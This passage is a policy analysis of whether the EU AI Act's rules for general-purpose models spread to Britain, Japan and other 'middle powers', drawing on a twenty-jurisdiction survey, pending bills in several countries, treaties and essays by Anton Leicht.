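The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 rules for services such as energy, transport, water and health, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. A week after Narayan's statement, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

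Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise them if they refused. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

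A month later, in another opinion article, *Cyber security*, Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, describes a narrower clause. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of something the clause would capture, he said he might have to write to her.

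The two accounts differ partly because Smith stresses what ministers could do with the bill's powers over suppliers once secondary legislation fills in the details, while Miller stresses what would trigger the new power. Miller's account is closer to the government's stated purpose. Smith may still be right that the bill could reach a foreign developer, but that would be because an essential service depended on its model. An equally capable frontier model that no such service used could fall outside the bill's reach.

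This differs from the EU's approach, where capability or training compute puts a model in the upper tier before anything has gone wrong. Britain's AI clause resembles the EU's rules only in a general way, since any regulator of a technical subject will want to ask questions, run tests and impose penalties, though the caption to Smith's article describes Britain as following in the EU's regulatory footsteps. Miller writes that the Hugging Face attack is widely seen as the reason for the clause, and the attack is enough to explain it without EU influence.

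The rest of the bill does draw on EU law. It amends 2018 regulations that put an EU directive on network security into British law while Britain was still a member. The EU has since replaced that directive with a stricter one, NIS2, and the British government said in 2025 that it would align with the new version where appropriate. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* mentions the bill's requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which matches the first deadline in NIS2. As introduced, the bill also allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

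The 2018 regulations don't count as a Brussels effect, because EU membership required Britain to adopt them. Updating them along European lines after Brexit might count, but as an effect of EU cybersecurity law. If British regulators fine an AI developer a share of its turnover under this bill, it would be a mistake to trace the fine to Article 101 of the AI Act.

The bill's only computing-related threshold is based on a data centre's IT load, not on the number of operations used to train a model. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as 1 megawatt for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner.

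The Lords added the clause, and MPs debated the bill in late November, probably on the 24th. At the end of the month the government was still planning to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, so the clause was not yet law in early December.

### Two committees ask for more

Parliamentary committees wanted a full AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a single regulator, duties that increase with the level of risk, and a ban on some uses. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* gives subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data as examples of uses to ban. The AI Act also restricts several uses of biometric data and bans manipulation by "subliminal techniques", a phrase specific enough to suggest that the committee had the EU text in mind. Sophie Sheldon of the law firm Simmons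 & Simmons described the possible result as "a more EU AI Act-style framework". If the committee did borrow from the Act, it borrowed the prohibitions and risk classes, neither of which is in the chapter on general-purpose models.

The Commons business committee published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a release, or suspend a service whose risks nobody could control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

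The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards. The table sets them beside the EU's rules for models.

| Weakness named by the committee | Position under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | The Act sets no such limit; signatories of the Code choose their own |
| No statutory power to access models | The AI Office can demand access for an evaluation |
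| No independent verification of safety claims | In the Code, but not in Article 55 |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Disputed, because the Act's definition excludes models still in development |
| No mandatory, independently scrutinised assessment before a high-risk system is deployed | Developers must evaluate, but need no approval to release |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Serious incidents only |
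| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market; no clear power over training |
| Too few safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed | No special safeguard for published weights |
| Poor liability rules and routes to redress | Outside the chapter on models |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protection through an older EU directive |

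Of the items on the committee's list, only the power to access models and the protection of whistleblowers have a straightforward EU counterpart. On most of the others, the committee asks for more than the EU requires, especially on training and on who decides what is too dangerous. Copying Chapter V would therefore leave much of the committee's list unmet.

The committee's hearings are a more likely source of the list than the EU text. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether it had met it. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged them from speaking up. The committee heard this a few months after the Hugging Face attack and could have written the list without consulting the EU text.

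There is also a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to seriously damage the country's security. It would also let the government restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence. The EU has no such ban. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, which Sobel's lacked.

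### The government's position in December

Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned strongly about the dangers of AI but did not promise a frontier bill when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He read from a letter, sent to him the day before, in which AISI wrote that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though this was highly uncertain. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also said that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions.

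His main proposal was for Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek agreement on four points: people should keep control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how companies manage risks, and the technology should benefit the public. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he wanted leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

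The second and third points resemble provisions in Article 55 and the Code, SB 53, and the Hiroshima code. Burnham asked other countries to agree to duties that British law did not impose on anyone. There is a case for seeking international agreement first, since the leading developers are mostly American and a British law might only delay British access to their models. But the summit would come almost three and a half years after Labour's manifesto, and a compact would bind companies only through national laws.

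### Rejecting the EU's model or avoiding regulation

Japan and Britain may lack EU-like rules because their governments studied the EU's model and rejected it, or because they were reluctant to put binding duties on AI developers at all. If they objected to the EU's design, they should be willing to consider another one, whereas governments reluctant to impose any binding duties should turn down demanding proposals from any source.

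Britain's record fits a general reluctance to regulate AI better than an objection to the EU's rules. The government put off its own manifesto promise, which drew little on EU law. It also resisted two proposals that have no counterpart in the AI Act, Lord Clement-Jones's "kill switch" and Lord Birt's single cyber regulator. It opposed the kill switch on the ground that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The stated reasons for delay were American policy, the wish for a broader bill and the view that no bill was needed. Ministers did not mainly argue that the EU had chosen the wrong threshold or definition.

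Reluctance to regulate "at all" would be too strong, however. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom fine platforms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and the cyber bill adds duties for data centres and IT companies. The reluctance is specific to the developers of powerful models, and dependence on foreign companies is a plausible reason. Smith argues that Britain needs quick access to American and Chinese models and has no general-purpose developer of its own. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American.)

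Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, relative to the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. If she is right, the AI Act can't explain most of the delays, because Britain's rate was more than half the EU's without the Act. Ministers may still fear adding to the delays.

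Japan has also regulated technology firmly. In 2024 its parliament passed a law on competition in smartphone software that has much in common with the EU's Digital Markets Act, with fines of 20% of the relevant domestic turnover. This suggests that Japan has no settled objection to European digital rules or to fining American technology companies. In AI, however, the government decided that slow adoption was the bigger problem, and it dropped a plan for binding duties that the governing party had drafted largely from American commitments.

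The rejection explanation has some support in both countries. The Japanese panel considered the AI Act and recommended a lighter approach, and British ministers have long presented the lack of a general AI law as an advantage over the EU. Knowing the EU text and deciding against it is a form of rejection. But both governments also declined milder and differently designed rules, so a better-drafted AI Act would probably not have changed their minds.

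### Verdicts on the five provisions

For Japan, the verdicts apply to the AI Promotion Act. For Britain, they apply to the law in force in early December 2026.

| Provision | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal class for general-purpose models | Absent; one definition covers all AI | Absent; the promised rules for "the most powerful AI models" never reached a bill |
| Upper tier set by compute or designation | Absent; the governing party's 2024 draft had designation, and the government dropped it | Absent |
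| Binding safety duties on developers | Absent; voluntary guidelines adopt the G7's code | Absent; AISI tests by agreement |
| Documentation and copyright duties | Absent | Absent; the government defeated a disclosure duty in Parliament |
| Regulator with fines and foreign reach | Absent; guidance and advice only | Absent; the cyber bill might bring in some developers as suppliers |

Japan's verdict on copyright is the firmest of the ten. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed developers to use protected works for data analysis, including commercial training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. An EU-style opt-out would withdraw part of the permission that Japanese law deliberately gave developers.

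The British verdict on a regulator is the least secure. If the cyber bill passes and ministers use it to reach AI developers, Britain will have a regulator with turnover-based fines and some power over foreign companies. On the evidence so far, the verdict would then change to "parallel", because the structure comes from network-security law and the events of summer 2026 prompted the AI clause.

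## Other countries and international agreements

In a working paper of August 2026, Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions that they call "AI middle powers": Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. According to published estimates, no company based in any of them had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Each has to govern models that foreign companies build, but can neither license nor tax those companies.

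Few governments in this position have the staff to design model rules from scratch, so a ready-made European text should be most useful to them. If the EU's chapter on general-purpose models had become a global template, these governments should have copied it.

### What the survey counted

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministries' websites in June and July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI, or if it had provisions aimed at risks specific to such models. That left 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills.

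The survey covers the provisions in these documents on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and checking claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It does not cover documentation and copyright duties, which are also part of the EU rules. Each section of a document normally counts as one provision, so the totals show how much governments have written on a subject, not how strict they are. A guideline with twelve mild sections adds more to the total than a statute with one severe section.

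The researchers found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law that is in force. Of the 85, the EU has 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the jurisdictions studied have none of their own, including France and Germany, where the EU's AI Act applies directly.

Brazil's second place is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because the provisions come from instruments on criminal law, the courts and elections. One instrument sets rules for how courts adopt AI and another covers synthetic material in election campaigns, but neither puts a duty on the company that built the model.

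The 22% probably understates the pressure on some companies. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI to financial institutions in February 2026. The guidance is not law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. Foreign model developers have no such licence to lose, so this kind of pressure mostly does not affect the companies that Chapter V of the AI Act regulates.

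### The model class did not spread

The AI Act classifies AI both by risky use and by type of model. Schwab and colleagues conclude that, outside Korea, other governments took up the classification by use but not the one by model type. They found that no government in the sample had adopted the EU's class of general-purpose AI models by name.

The survey's data on definitions support the part about models. Only 20 of the 101 documents are binding, and five of those define general-purpose AI or something close to it:

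- the EU's AI Act;
- South Korea's framework act;
- the Korean enforcement decree;
- an Australian online-safety standard of 2024, which binds suppliers of internet services;
- Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which binds the courts. (The paper's text counts this as hard law, while its list of references labels it soft law.)

Outside the EU, only the two Korean texts use such a definition to put duties on developers. The other 15 binding documents impose duties without defining the class.

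The vocabulary did not spread much either. The 101 documents contain 52 definitions, of which 27 define "generative AI" and eight define "general-purpose AI". The two terms cover different systems. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, so the term includes a small image generator but might exclude a very capable model that generates no content. More than two thirds of the definitions leave out the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the core of the EU's definition. Only the EU and Korea use a test such as training compute to decide which models a rule covers.

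Guidance on loss of control from three governments outside the EU doesn't share the European text's wording. If those governments had worked from that text, they would probably have kept some of it. Ethics documents in the Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. An assessment framework in New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for a real-time kill switch. India's 2025 guidelines say a human should approve critical actions that a system would otherwise take alone. The EU's Code of Practice sets out when a developer should not proceed with a model. No two of these have the same threshold or trigger.

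The claim that governments adopted the high-risk rules is weaker. The main evidence is that duties to evaluate AI mostly depend on how a system is used, with 43 provisions addressing deployers and 40 addressing developers. But regulators of banks, courts and broadcasters have always written rules about uses, and 113 of the 144 public bodies in the survey existed before they became responsible for AI. An Indian financial guideline on AI in banking, for example, may be a financial regulator's usual response to banks using AI, written in parallel with the EU rules rather than copied from them.

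Peru borrowed from the EU's AI rules, but not from the chapter on general-purpose models. Bologa's article for CEPA describes two Peruvian AI laws that resemble the EU's framework, along with seventeen bills, though analysts warned that the country lacked the means to enforce them. Schwab and colleagues found no definition of general-purpose AI in Peru and no provisions on evaluating such models.

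### How far to trust the survey

The paper is inconsistent about whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, a question that matters for the Brussels effect. According to the abstract, none does, but the chapter on evaluation lists two binding duties, one in Article 55 of the AI Act and the other in Article 30 of Korea's framework act.

The abstract is almost certainly right, because Article 30 supports voluntary testing and does not require model developers to do any. In KLRI's English version, the article's heading is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness".

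The paper also contains smaller errors. For example, its main table of findings lists Taiwan as having provisions on evaluation, but the text lists it among the jurisdictions with none. The paper is a draft, and its authors invite comments. Anyone who relies on a single table entry should check it against the law.

The survey's 587 records consist of 382 provisions and 205 findings that a jurisdiction had nothing on a subject. Anthropic's model Claude Opus helped to extract 471 of the records, 98 of them from translated text. A researcher compared every provision with the source before accepting it, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. But nobody on the team read Korean, Arabic, Hebrew or German well, which may explain the mistake over Article 30.

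The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which partly explains why the EU covers all four subjects well. This bias helps in judging whether other countries copied the EU, because researchers looking for provisions like the EU's should have found them easily, and they found very few.

The survey's sample is the more serious limit. It excludes the United States and China by design, and Vietnam is not among the twenty. The finding that nobody adopted the EU's model class therefore does not cover Chinese or Vietnamese law, and a single statute in either country that contained that class would be an important exception. The survey also cannot test Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that China was more likely than the United States to copy European rules.

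### Five bills that came closest

Governments in Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Canada considered general AI laws with binding duties. The table shows the status of each on 30 July 2026.

| Country | Proposal | Duties it would put on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Risk assessment, evaluation, incident reports | Approved by the Senate in late 2024, then in committee |
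| Chile | Government bill of May 2024 | Risk assessment, evaluation | In committee, without the new government's support |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill of February 2026 | Risk assessment, evaluation | In committee |
| Nigeria | Digital economy bill of November 2025 | Risk assessment, evaluation | In committee |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022 | Risk-based duties similar to the EU's | Lapsed |

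Schwab and colleagues write that the first four would together be the only laws outside the EU to impose binding evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting on developers, but in their own breakdown only Brazil's bill covers all three. They found no reporting duty in Chile or Nigeria, and only a promise in Kenya's national strategy to set up a reporting channel.

Chile provides the clearest evidence of copying. A Chilean expert told the researchers that the government's substitute text was closely modelled on the AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the public hearings. Both this expert and a second one said that the bill would go no further in its present form and that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

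The bill's text seems to support only part of the expert's account of its origin. Its definition includes the ability to perform a variety of tasks, as the EU's does, but it describes an AI system, not a model. The EU defines the two separately because the distinction determines who has the duties. Rules about models apply to the developer, while rules about systems may apply to a company that builds a product with someone else's model. If Chile had passed the bill, its legal class would probably have counted as adapted.

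Brazil's bill would sort AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, a structure like that of the EU's rules on uses of AI. According to CEPA, industry pressure had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions by the time the bill left the Senate. The bill leaves the deadline for reporting incidents to a sectoral authority that has not yet set one, so a company could hardly breach the duty by reporting late.

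The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would both have a regulator accredit AI auditors, which suggests an influence other than the EU. Schwab and colleagues trace this arrangement to financial and standards regulation, and the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require an outside audit. Kenya's bill would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, which very few countries have given to a body that deals only with AI. Nigeria's bill defines generative AI by what it produces and does not mention generality.

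CEPA describes Canada's AI bill as mirroring the European approach, but the bill never became law. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law there, because the government's priority was to turn research into business. Canada also has a voluntary code, but the expert thought it had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it. The government has chosen to expand its AI safety institute, which can study models but cannot order developers to change them.

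The four pending bills have no compute threshold and do not let a regulator designate models, so they would not create an equivalent of the EU's upper tier. None of the five countries has brought into force binding safety duties for frontier developers.

The objections that held these bills back were mostly about their wider effect on business. Chile and Brazil put duties on developers in the same bill as rules for everyone who uses AI in hiring, lending or public services, so opposition to those rules also held back the duties on developers. California passed a law that covers only frontier developers. A government that wanted only the EU's rules for general-purpose models could have done the same, and far fewer domestic companies would have objected. No government in the sample is known to have tried this, which suggests that those rules had little appeal on their own.

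The four countries with pending bills also rank low on an index that Schwab and colleagues built from measures such as economic weight, computing infrastructure and diplomatic influence. Brazil is twelfth of nineteen, Chile fourteenth, Nigeria seventeenth and Kenya last. The researchers leave open whether governments with less of an AI industry to protect find it easier to propose strict rules or harder to pass them.

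### Treaties and the G7

International agreements could have spread the EU rules without any country copying the Act. The only binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024.

The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD. Article 16 covers the risks and effects of AI systems in general, and the text does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the jurisdictions in the survey negotiated or signed the convention, but doing so gave none of them a duty specific to general-purpose models. A country could ratify the convention and comply with it fully without having an equivalent of the EU's chapter on general-purpose models.

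Its reach is also uneven. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members. No country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

The G7's Hiroshima process is closer to the EU's rules for general-purpose models because it covers only the most advanced systems. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions belong to its group of "Friends", but membership commits them to little. Apart from the EU, only Japan, Korea, Britain and Kenya have a definition that mentions how advanced a model is, and they could have taken that idea from the G7's code, which is older than the AI Act. The EU takes part in G7 meetings and may have influenced the code, but Japan and the United States also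 influenced it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Schwab and colleagues checked whether national rules could form the basis of such an agreement. They counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies.

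EU law would be a poor starting point for such an agreement. Most of its bans are on uses of AI, and eight of them, such as the ban on scraping facial images, fall outside the six subjects on which the campaign found agreement. Only the duties in Article 55 and the Code concern dangerous capabilities, and they require developers to assess and reduce risks without listing capabilities that no model may have.

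### Norway, Switzerland and the conditions of market access

The EU can also make access to its market depend on another country's laws, as the GDPR does for transfers of personal data. Data can flow freely to a country once the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, which finds the country's rules "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Japan already had a data-protection law, but it had to adopt supplementary rules for data from Europe. A study cited in ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* found that digital trade was up to 14% higher for countries with an adequacy decision.

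The chapter on general-purpose models has no such clause. If Kenya copied Article 55 word for word into its law, its companies would not get easier access to the European market.

The European Economic Area extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt the relevant EU law in return. CEPA reports that Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own legislation. Once this is complete, the model rules, including all five provisions, will apply in Norway in the EU's own words. But this copying follows from a treaty, so it is not a Brussels effect under the definition used here. Siegmann and Anderljung, who counted any spread of EU rules abroad, could include it.

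Countries that want to join the EU have to bring their laws into line with the EU's before they become members. If a candidate country adopts the AI Act, this shows that it wants to join, but it is hardly evidence that its parliament would have chosen the text otherwise.

Switzerland is a useful comparison because it is rich, lies in the middle of Europe and sells heavily to the EU, but is outside the European Economic Area. According to CEPA, it has rejected the AI Act's approach and plans to implement the Council of Europe's convention through targeted changes to existing laws. Swiss authorities want to remain compatible with the EU to protect their companies, but they are wary of adding EU-style requirements at home. The survey includes one Swiss instrument, which contains a prohibition. Switzerland has no definition of general-purpose AI and no duty to evaluate models or report incidents.

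Norway and Switzerland are both wealthy neighbours of the EU that depend on its market, but only Norway is adopting the model rules. Two cases cannot prove much, but the obvious difference is that Norway has a treaty obligation. If the Swiss are also relying on the Act's reach over foreign companies, as the survey's expert reviewer thought, that reach gives nearby governments a reason not to legislate.

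### The objection from poorer countries' interests

ITIF says countries in the Global South should reject European digital rules altogether. It calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism", arguing that the EU uses its market to make governments adopt laws they had no part in writing and that don't suit their economies or administrations.

Most of the evidence comes from the GDPR. When ITIF wrote, 16 adequacy decisions were in operation, and only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted GDPR-style rules without receiving one. ITIF's clearest example is Kenya, which borrowed heavily from the GDPR although the African Union already had a convention on data protection. The EU supported Kenya's bill and later held it up as a model, but Kenya took on the burdens of the European law without receiving its main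 benefit, an adequacy decision.

The figures on economic damage are less convincing. ITIF cites a study in which data restrictions account for a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output and a 7.8% fall in Indonesia's between 2013 and 2018. Such restrictions may well have harmed both countries, but the GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, so copying it can explain little of the earlier fall.

ITIF's objection is also weaker for general-purpose models. Nobody is offering Kenya adequacy in return for an AI law, so the pressure ITIF describes is mostly absent. If Kenya copied the EU's upper tier, the safety duties would apply to a few foreign developers, because no Kenyan company trains models of that size. A Nairobi firm that built a small Swahili model would have to write documentation and have a copyright policy, which could be a burden, but it would not have to assess systemic risks. ITIF's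 complaint about compliance costs for local firms is much stronger against the high-risk rules, which would cover any local company that sold hiring or credit software.

Its point about administrative capacity does carry over. Regulators need staff who can read a developer's risk assessment and decide whether it is good enough, and even the EU's AI Office has few of them. A Kenyan commissioner would compete for the same scarce experts on a far smaller budget.

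ITIF wants poorer countries to write their own flexible rules and coordinate them regionally. Iradukunda suggests a way to use the European rules that would take fewer resources. A country could keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted into the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office, which could then investigate the developer. The country would benefit from the EU's enforcement powers without copying its law. Schwab and colleagues report a drawback that Iradukunda also recognizes, which is that the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda and choose the methods. The plan would also depend on the AI Office being willing to act on an incident in Nairobi, even though it is accountable to Europeans.

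### American control over access

ITIF sees the EU as the strong party that imposes its rules on weaker ones. For frontier AI, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that the EU is itself among the weaker ones, because the companies and the models are American. In an essay of July 2026, Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, lists several ways in which developers or the American government had recently limited foreign access:

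- In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model to a list of organisations that at first included no foreign company or government. When it wanted to extend the list, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power.
- OpenAI then limited the release of its cybersecurity model in a similar way.
- An executive order gave the American government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release.
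- The Trump administration used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, which effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5.

None of these was a response to another country's AI law, so they are not evidence that Washington has punished anyone for copying the EU's rules, but they do show that it could. They also affect Bradford's first condition, under which companies comply rather than lose a large market. That condition assumes the developer has plenty to sell. If computing power is short and a developer has to ration its best model anyway, countries with demanding rules may get access last. The EU might be a large enough market to avoid this, but Chile is not.

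### Whether outsiders can constrain frontier developers

Six months earlier, Leicht had argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that advocates of AI safety should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers through the laws of other countries.

He partly accepts the logic of the Brussels effect. The AI Act formally sets conditions for entering a market, but if a developer has to change how it trains a model to meet them, the Act in effect regulates development. He thinks the EU would be unlikely to hold out if a requirement seriously hurt a developer, because the developer could ask the American government for help and use its own economic weight.

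Leicht also explains why the GDPR's success would be hard to repeat. A law that relies on market power works best the first time, when officials can settle it quietly and companies have built their systems around it before politicians notice. AI is now a leading political issue, the American government watches closely who regulates its technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. This fits Park's account of how Korea treated American companies' objections to its law.

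He says the Act's general weaknesses apply least to its provisions on general-purpose AI, and he calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool". But he is unsure how much the resulting transparency adds to what California's SB 53 already requires, and he doubts the difference was worth the effort.

Leicht wrote this before the Commission could enforce the model rules. The Commission's requests for information since then are weak evidence against his prediction, because it concerned requirements that become burdensome and answering a letter takes a company little effort. No fine or order to withdraw a model has yet tested the prediction.

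He also thinks the attempt does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss a safety proposal as "European-style", and in other countries the advocates seem to be using national influence for a global cause. He would rather they helped governments resist AI-enabled crime and attacks, and cope if income moves from local workers to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

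Schwab and colleagues reply that most governments in their sample have already done what he recommends. The great majority of the provisions they found concern how people deploy and buy AI, what platforms carry and what banks rely on. Very few apply to a model before its release. They see this as a different design rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. They also believe middle powers can do useful work without a treaty, for example by attaching legal consequences to the tests their safety institutes already run. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

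The reply is a fair defence of these governments, but it weakens the case for a Brussels effect. If nearly every government outside the EU regulates deployment, then nearly all of them have left the regulation of developers to the EU, California and the US federal government. The reply also offers little evidence on whether Leicht is right that a country that tried to regulate developers would fail, since hardly any have tried.

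The two sides might agree on government purchasing. Schwab and colleagues think that several large economies could influence developers by asking for the same evidence of safety before they buy. This needs no new statute and works with foreign suppliers that want the contract. Leicht does not object to such conditions, but he warns against rules that favour domestic suppliers, which he says are already appearing in large parts of Europe and East Asia. Schwab and colleagues found no such rule in their 101 documents. Both may be right, because a preference for local software is industrial policy and would not have met the survey's inclusion criteria.
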